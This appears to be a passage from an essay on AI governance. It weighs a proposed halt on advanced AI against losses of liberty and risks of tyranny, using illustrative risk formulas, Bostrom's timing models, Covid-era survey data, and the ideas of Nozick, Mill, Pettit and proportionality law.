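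Time is a further problem. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* favours deliberation in as many countries as possible, leading to a global assembly, but warns that there may not be enough years left. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly do a smaller job before a crisis, setting limits on emergency action. It could later review whether officials had acted legitimately. Its members would not need classified evidence to decide, for example, that inspectors may enter a data centre but not a home. If a dangerous model later turned up on a home computer, officials would have to get that rule changed or break it.

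## How can lost liberty be weighed against a lower risk of catastrophe?

An assembly that let inspectors into data centres but kept them out of homes would be deciding how much danger to accept for the sake of privacy. Governments regularly make such decisions, usually without stating their assumptions. Writing the assumptions down as numbers shows which ones people disagree about, though it doesn't make the numbers accurate.

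### A simple comparison

Let extinction count as a loss of 1, and measure every other loss as a fraction of that. A halt is then worth its price if:

*p* × *r* > *t* × *u* + *c*

- *p* is the chance of an AI catastrophe without a halt.
- *r* is the share of that chance that a halt would remove.
- *t* is the net chance of permanent tyranny that a halt would add.
- *u* is how bad such a tyranny would be compared with extinction.
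- *c* is the ordinary loss of liberty, such as inspections and banned research, on the same scale.

The two cases below are illustrations, since nobody has measured any of these quantities.

Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent and a halt would remove half of it, which is a gain of 5 points. If a permanent tyranny would be 0.8 times as bad as extinction and the ordinary loss of liberty is 0.5 per cent, the halt wins as long as *t* is below:

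(5 − 0.5) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 5.6 points

Caplan guesses that the chance of a totalitarian world government is 0.1 per cent if there are as many countries as now, and 25 per cent if only one is left. The first figure is below that limit and the second is above it, so a halt that kept countries separate could pass easily, while one that merged them would probably fail.

If the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent and a halt would remove only a tenth of it, the gain is 0.5 points. That equals the ordinary loss of liberty, so any added chance of tyranny would make the halt worse than no halt.

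The limit depends heavily on *u*. Some people think life under a permanent tyranny would still be mostly worth living. If *u* is 0.3, the halt in the first case can raise the risk of tyranny by up to 15 points and still be worthwhile. Others think endless oppression would be worse than nobody existing, and if *u* is 1.5, the limit drops to 3 points.

Two mistakes make a halt look better than it is. One is to compare it with doing nothing, when governments that rejected a halt would probably take other measures. If better defences and liability rules would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 6, the halt should get credit only for reducing the remaining 6. In the first case, that lowers the limit on *t* from 5.6 points to 3.1. The other is to count a catastrophe as prevented when the halt only postponed it. If nobody knew more about controlling AI after a ten-year halt, *r* would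 be close to zero, apart from the ten years people had lived in the meantime.

The numbers also depend on one another. Stricter enforcement would catch more secret projects but also give the enforcer more power to abuse. The table compares three hypothetical designs, with *u* set at 0.8 and net gains given in points.

| Design | *r* | *t* | *c* | Net gain if *p* is 3% | if *p* is 10% | if *p* is 30% |
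|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and occasional visits | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| Permanent inspectors and a research ban | 0.6 | 3 | 0.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 | 15.1 |
| The same, plus monitoring of private computers | 0.7 | 6 | 1 | −3.7 | 1.2 | 15.2 |

With these figures, the mildest design breaks even at a 3 per cent danger, the middle one is best at 10 per cent, and monitoring everyone is barely better than the middle one even at 30 per cent. Different figures would change these thresholds, but the pattern is likely to hold wherever each increase in enforcement removes less danger and adds more power than the last.

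### If a halt makes tyranny less likely

The net figure *t* can be negative, because a halt would also delay the AI that a small group might use to seize power. If the enforcer adds 2 points to the chance of permanent tyranny and the delay removes 3 by preventing AI-assisted coups, then *t* is −1, and the halt in the second case is better by 0.8 points instead of breaking even. If *t* is below about −0.6, the halt is better even if the chance of extinction is zero.

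Someone who thinks developers can control AI, but fears they would use it to seize power, could support a halt. They would have to show that a halt works better than less drastic protections against coups, such as audits for secret loyalties. Advocates also cannot count the risks of extinction and of rule by a few people in full, because a higher chance of one leaves less room for the other. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 95 per cent can assign at most 5 per cent to futures in which a few people rule through obedient AI.

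### How large is the ordinary loss of liberty?

A *c* of 0.5 per cent equals 40 million deaths on a scale where extinction means the death of 8 billion people. It is also equivalent to every living person losing 73 days from a remaining life of 40 years. Restrictions on a few thousand AI researchers, however harsh, could hardly add up to a loss that large, but decades of monitoring everybody's computers might.

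This calculation counts only people alive now. If future generations count too, extinction is a much greater loss, and any temporary burden matters far less by comparison. Permanent tyranny would still matter greatly, because it would ruin the lives of future generations too. People who give great weight to the distant future can therefore almost ignore *c* and compare the danger a halt removes with the risk that it leads to permanent tyranny.

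### What delay would cost

The comparison so far leaves out the good that advanced AI might do, which is the focus of Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He points out that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of the world's population. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, each year of a halt takes about 0.8 points off the halt's score on the scale above. In the first case, with no added tyranny, the halt is ahead by 4.5 points and would lose that lead in about six years.

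His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have on average about 40 years left to live. If AI could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, he estimates that they would live about 1,400 years more. Launching then raises life expectancy if the chance *x* of killing everyone satisfies:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 per cent, but that limit depends heavily on the medical assumption. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

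Waiting makes sense if researchers can use the time to reduce the danger. In his basic timing model, the best number of years to wait is:

ln[*P* × (*m*₀ + *s*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)] ÷ *s*

Here *P* is the initial risk, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate today (1 in 40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and *s* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, *s* is 0.105, and an initial risk of 50 per cent gives a wait of 9.4 years. If the part in square brackets is less than 1, waiting costs more lives than it saves. The formula gives these waits:

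| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | none | 1.6 years | 1.0 year |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

Fast safety progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow progress usually makes it pointless. A long wait can still be justified under very slow progress if the danger is close to certain. MIRI holds roughly these views about progress and danger, so even a model that counts only the interests of living people supports a halt of decades on MIRI's assumptions.

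In Bostrom's models, the wait usually gets longer if people care less about distant years or are unwilling to gamble the life they have. He also expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study a finished system, so in many of his models the pause comes just before release and lasts months or a few years. When he adds safety tests, the best plan is for developers to launch soon if a system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, with no fixed date. This plan works only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

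The old and the sick have the least time to wait, and the poor have the least to lose, so he concludes that all of them should generally prefer an earlier launch. A planner who gave extra weight to the worst off would therefore choose a shorter delay. But this argument assumes that the benefits would reach them, and he does not address who would gain most from AI.

### Where Bostrom puts the control apparatus

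None of these models includes anything like *t* or *c*. Bostrom discusses the harms of enforcement separately, in a list of ways a pause could backfire. One is that governments might create "a strong control apparatus" to enforce it, after which the future "shifts in a more totalitarian direction". He doesn't say how likely this is or how bad it would be. His tables therefore show how long people should wait if a pause needed no enforcement.

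He does distinguish between three kinds of pause, which carry different risks:

- A leading developer could use up its own lead. This needs no inspectors and ends when a competitor catches up, but the leaders in AI are now only months apart at most.
- One government could impose a moratorium. This could last longer, and if the armed forces were exempt, it could push AI into secret military projects and make a coup more likely.
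- Many governments could agree on a prohibition. With effective checks, this could avoid the military loophole. But no country would be left where development continued, so the ban might become permanent, and the enforcement system might itself lead towards global totalitarianism.

Both kinds of ban could therefore raise *t*, though a worldwide one with effective checks would be less likely to do so through a coup. He also sees the same problem as in the invented designs above, that a loosely enforced agreement would leave AI development to the least cooperative states. He thinks a more limited agreement might reduce some of these risks. If American and Chinese projects were about equally close to building dangerous systems, the two countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors confirming that the largest AI centres were idle. This would restrict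 liberty far less than the MIRI agreement, but it would help only if researchers could learn enough during the pause.

He also explains how a temporary halt might never end, even if nobody wanted to keep power. Officials might keep putting off the launch of a superintelligence, as a swimmer keeps putting off getting into cold water. The decision-makers might also always be healthy and not very old, so waiting a few more decades would make sense for them. By the time those decades had passed, others like them would have taken their place. He thinks competition would normally prevent endless delay, so the danger is greatest under a single international body with broad discretion.

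### What people say they would give up

If the right values for *c* and *u* depend on what people care about, one way to find them is to ask. The largest study of this kind, *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023), used two surveys from the Covid-19 pandemic, with about 550,000 responses from 15 countries. The first covered about 1,000 people a week in each of 13 countries between March 2020 and January 2021. The second, which had more detailed questions, covered 13,352 people in seven countries in March and April 2020.

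One question asked almost directly for *r*. Respondents said how many of every 100 expected Covid deaths a policy would have to prevent for them to support it. Among those given no extra information, the average answer was 55 for letting the government track everyone's phone location and contacts, and 49 for letting it track only people who had tested positive. The average was 52 for letting police arrest people who left home without permission, and 43 for merely recommending that people stay at home.

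These answers suggest that people want a large benefit in return for surveillance, but the answers are not precise enough to use as weights. An arrest is a far greater loss of liberty than a piece of advice, yet the answers for the two differed by only nine lives.

To find out whether fear changes such judgements, Alsan and colleagues showed a random half of respondents outside China an explanation of how quickly infections grow, how they overwhelm hospitals and how public health measures help. A rise in worry of one standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary, increased willingness to sacrifice one's own rights by 16 percentage points. It also reduced by 14 the number of lives that tracking everyone would have to save for respondents to accept it. As a check, the researchers used weekly changes in local Covid deaths instead of the experiment. The same rise in worry then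 increased willingness to sacrifice one's own rights by 10.5 points and to suspend democratic procedures by 22.9 points.

The information itself had a much smaller effect. It raised worry by only about 0.13 standard deviations, and so changed willingness to give up rights by roughly 2 points. The larger figures are estimates of what a much greater increase in worry might do. This assumes that the information changed people's views mainly by making them worry about health.

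The averages also leave out differences between groups. People in the poorest quarter were 14 points less willing to give up rights than those in the richest quarter, and Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans. South Koreans who had fled the North during the Korean War, or had a close relative who did, were also much less willing. The people with most reason to expect abuse thus seem to value their rights more, and using a single worldwide figure for *c* would override their preferences.

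*The Health of Democracies during the Pandemic* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) reports another experiment, with 8,206 people in five Western democracies. Some were told how China and South Korea had infringed civil liberties to contain the virus, and they became less willing to sacrifice rights and more worried about losing them in the long run.

People's willingness to sacrifice rights depends partly on which danger they have just heard described. A government that wanted a halt could raise support by publicising the risk from AI, and a company that opposed one could lower it by publicising the risk from surveillance. Support may also fade. Between the end of March and mid-June 2020, willingness to sacrifice rights fell by as much as a fifth of a standard deviation as Covid cases dropped. Covid deaths were at least counted every week, whereas a successful halt would produce no deaths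 to count, so its supporters might struggle to keep the public's consent for decades without exaggerating the danger.

### Rights as limits

Some philosophers would object to the comparison whatever numbers went into it. Nozick held that a person may accept a loss now for a greater benefit later, but that nobody may impose a loss on one person to benefit others, because no larger being enjoys the total. He saw rights as limits on what anyone may do, even when violating one would prevent more violations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates this with a murderer who is about to kill three people. If the only way to stop him is to kill an innocent fourth person, Nozick's view forbids it.

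On this view, a government may not silence a researcher just because the total benefits would outweigh the costs, but it may stop a company whose own work endangers everyone.

Nozick's account of boundaries is less strict in places. In his chapter on risk, he allows people to cross some boundaries without consent if they fully compensate the person affected. If compensation is impossible, as it usually is for killing, they need consent first. Nobody could compensate the victims of extinction, so this rule would forbid a dangerous training run. The same rule would let a government ban the researcher's work if it compensated her fully. But in his later chapter on property, Nozick returns to requiring consent, and then no payment would be enough without hers. He wrote that a system of compensated crossings "embodies the use of persons as means". Libertarians can therefore quote him for or against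 a halt.

Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that Nozick relied on a restricted idea of natural rights without saying so, and that his justification of even a minimal state fails. A libertarian who agrees with Warren would doubt that any state has the authority to enforce a halt, though the same doubt would apply to ordinary police.

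In a footnote, Nozick also left open whether rights are absolute or whether people may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", a question he said he hoped largely to avoid. Human extinction would surely qualify as such a horror.

### Where would the limit give way?

Many philosophers who believe in such limits think that sufficiently bad consequences can override them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* contrasts absolutists, who follow Kant in holding that people must do right even if the world perishes, with threshold deontologists, who hold that a moral rule applies until the consequences of obeying it become terrible enough. For example, torturing an innocent person might be wrong if it would save two lives but permissible if it would save a thousand. The threshold may also rise with the seriousness of the wrong. A much smaller danger would then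 justify registering a company's chips than banning a professor's lectures, and bombing a data centre with people inside would require the greatest danger.

The weakness of this position is that nobody can say why the threshold should be 1,000 lives rather than 900 or 2,000. Applying it to a halt is harder still, because the catastrophe might not happen. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. If expected deaths alone could cross a threshold of 1,000, almost any speculative fear of extinction would override people's rights. A more sensible rule would also require the danger to be reasonably likely. So *p* matters even to people who reject the comparison, since they still have to decide whether the world is anywhere near the threshold.

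Germany's constitutional court faced a version of this problem in 2006, when it struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane to save people on the ground. The passengers would probably have died anyway, but the judges held that the state may not use innocent people as a means of saving others. By similar reasoning, a German court might approve inspections of a data centre but forbid an attack that would kill its cleaners, however many lives the government expected to save.

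### Mill and the poison register

John Stuart Mill's harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859), allows society to use force against people only to prevent harm to others, not for their own good alone. This appears to justify enforcing a halt, because an escaped superintelligence would harm everybody. Mill also said that a "definite risk of damage" takes an action out of the sphere of liberty, so governments need not wait until the harm occurs.

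But he thought that governments abuse the power to prevent crimes more easily than the power to punish them, because officials can describe almost any freedom as useful to some criminal. His example was the sale of poisons, which people also used for innocent purposes. He opposed banning them or requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase. He accepted a register in which sellers recorded the buyer's name and address, the amount and the stated purpose. Buyers could still get what they wanted, and a poisoner would be easier to catch.

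A chip register is very similar to the register of poison sales that Mill proposed in On Liberty. Limits on training go further, since they forbid a use of the chips as well as recording it. Mill's register works by making offenders easier to catch afterwards, which would be too late if the harm were extinction. His principle can still support the limits if large training runs pose a definite risk to others.

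Mill would have found the research ban harder to accept. He argued that people should be free to publish the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law may punish someone for shouting it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Publishing a training method in a journal is closer to the first case, since readers have time to think and most of them intend no harm. Supporters of the ban can answer that Mill was defending opinions, and a training method is a set of instructions. Instructions, unlike opinions, can be dangerous even when the reader has plenty of time to think.

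### Freedom from anyone's unchecked power

Philip Pettit, an Irish political philosopher, argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree if somebody has the power to interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never uses it. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because he depends on the master's goodwill. Interference that the people affected can control, such as a fair law in a democracy, does not make them unfree in this sense.

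The term *t* represents tyranny as an event that may or may not happen. For Pettit, unchecked power is a loss from the day somebody acquires it, so part of the cost moves from *t* to *c* and becomes certain. Under the MIRI agreement, that loss would fall mainly on people in countries without a council seat.

The same objection applies to the companies. If a few executives controlled an obedient superintelligence, everyone else would depend on their goodwill, however generous they were. Developers already put other people's lives at risk, and most of those people cannot refuse. Anyone who shares Pettit's view of freedom therefore has a complaint against both the companies and the enforcers of a halt, and would want to know which of them ordinary people could challenge more easily.

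Concern for non-domination would favour the treaty that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which gives every member a vote, over the MIRI agreement. It would also favour requiring inspectors to give reasons, letting researchers appeal to an independent court, and allowing legislatures to reopen the rules. Each of these might slow enforcement and so lower *r*. Someone who values non-domination for its own sake would accept some of that extra danger, but someone who cares only about outcomes would not.

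### The proportionality test

Courts in Canada, Germany and much of Europe have a method for judging restrictions on liberty without quantifying every harm and benefit. Under the Canadian Supreme Court's version, set out in *R v Oakes* (1986), a measure that limits a right must serve an important aim, help to achieve it, restrict the right no more than necessary, and do enough good to justify the harm. Judges examine each measure separately, so they can approve one part of a halt and reject another.

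Chip tracking and the research ban have the same aim, and preventing extinction is clearly important enough.

**Does the measure help?** Chip tracking would help, at least against large clusters, and courts don't usually require a measure to work perfectly. The research ban would probably pass this step too, though the evidence for it is weaker because officials might miss secret research.

**Would something milder work as well?** A university with 50 chips could ask why the register starts at 16 chips and not at 100. The lower threshold is well justified, because 100 chips could finish a forbidden training run in 117 days, while 16 would need two years. Reporting without inspections would be milder still, but it would rely on cheaters to report honestly.

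The research ban is harder to defend at this step. A government could start by cutting funding, or restrict only the few methods that make hidden training easiest. It could also publish a fixed list of banned topics and let a judge review additions. Each option would restrict less speech, so the government would have to show that each would also work less well. Its best argument for a broad ban is that it may otherwise eventually have to monitor private computers, which would restrict far more people.

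Registering chips is a modest burden on owners, but forbidding scientists to publish, teach or pursue an idea, possibly for decades, is among the most serious limits on speech that a democracy can impose. The German legal theorist Robert Alexy argued that the more serious the interference with a right, the more certain the government must be of the facts behind it. By that standard, a disputed forecast of catastrophe might justify a chip register but not a research ban.

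Germany's constitutional court reasoned similarly in another 2006 decision. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, police in one German state had gathered records on about five million people to search for hidden terrorists, and had found none. The judges ruled that such a search requires a concrete danger, not just a general state of threat. The court might therefore let inspectors into a data centre under suspicion but refuse a search of everybody's computers based on the general danger of superintelligence.

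The simple comparison can also be applied to one measure at a time. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, chip tracking alone would remove a fifth of it, and adding the research ban would raise this to half. The ban then lowers the chance by a further 3 percentage points. If it also adds 1 point to the risk of tyranny and takes away liberty equivalent to 0.3 points, the gain outweighs these harms and the ban is worth having. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent and the ban removes only another tenth of it, the gain is 0.5 points and the same harms outweigh it.

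If a court upheld the register but struck down the ban, and training methods kept improving at the rate the drafters assume, the chip limit would reach ordinary computers in about four years. The government would then have to return to court with stronger evidence for the ban, ask for powers over private computers, or let the halt lapse.
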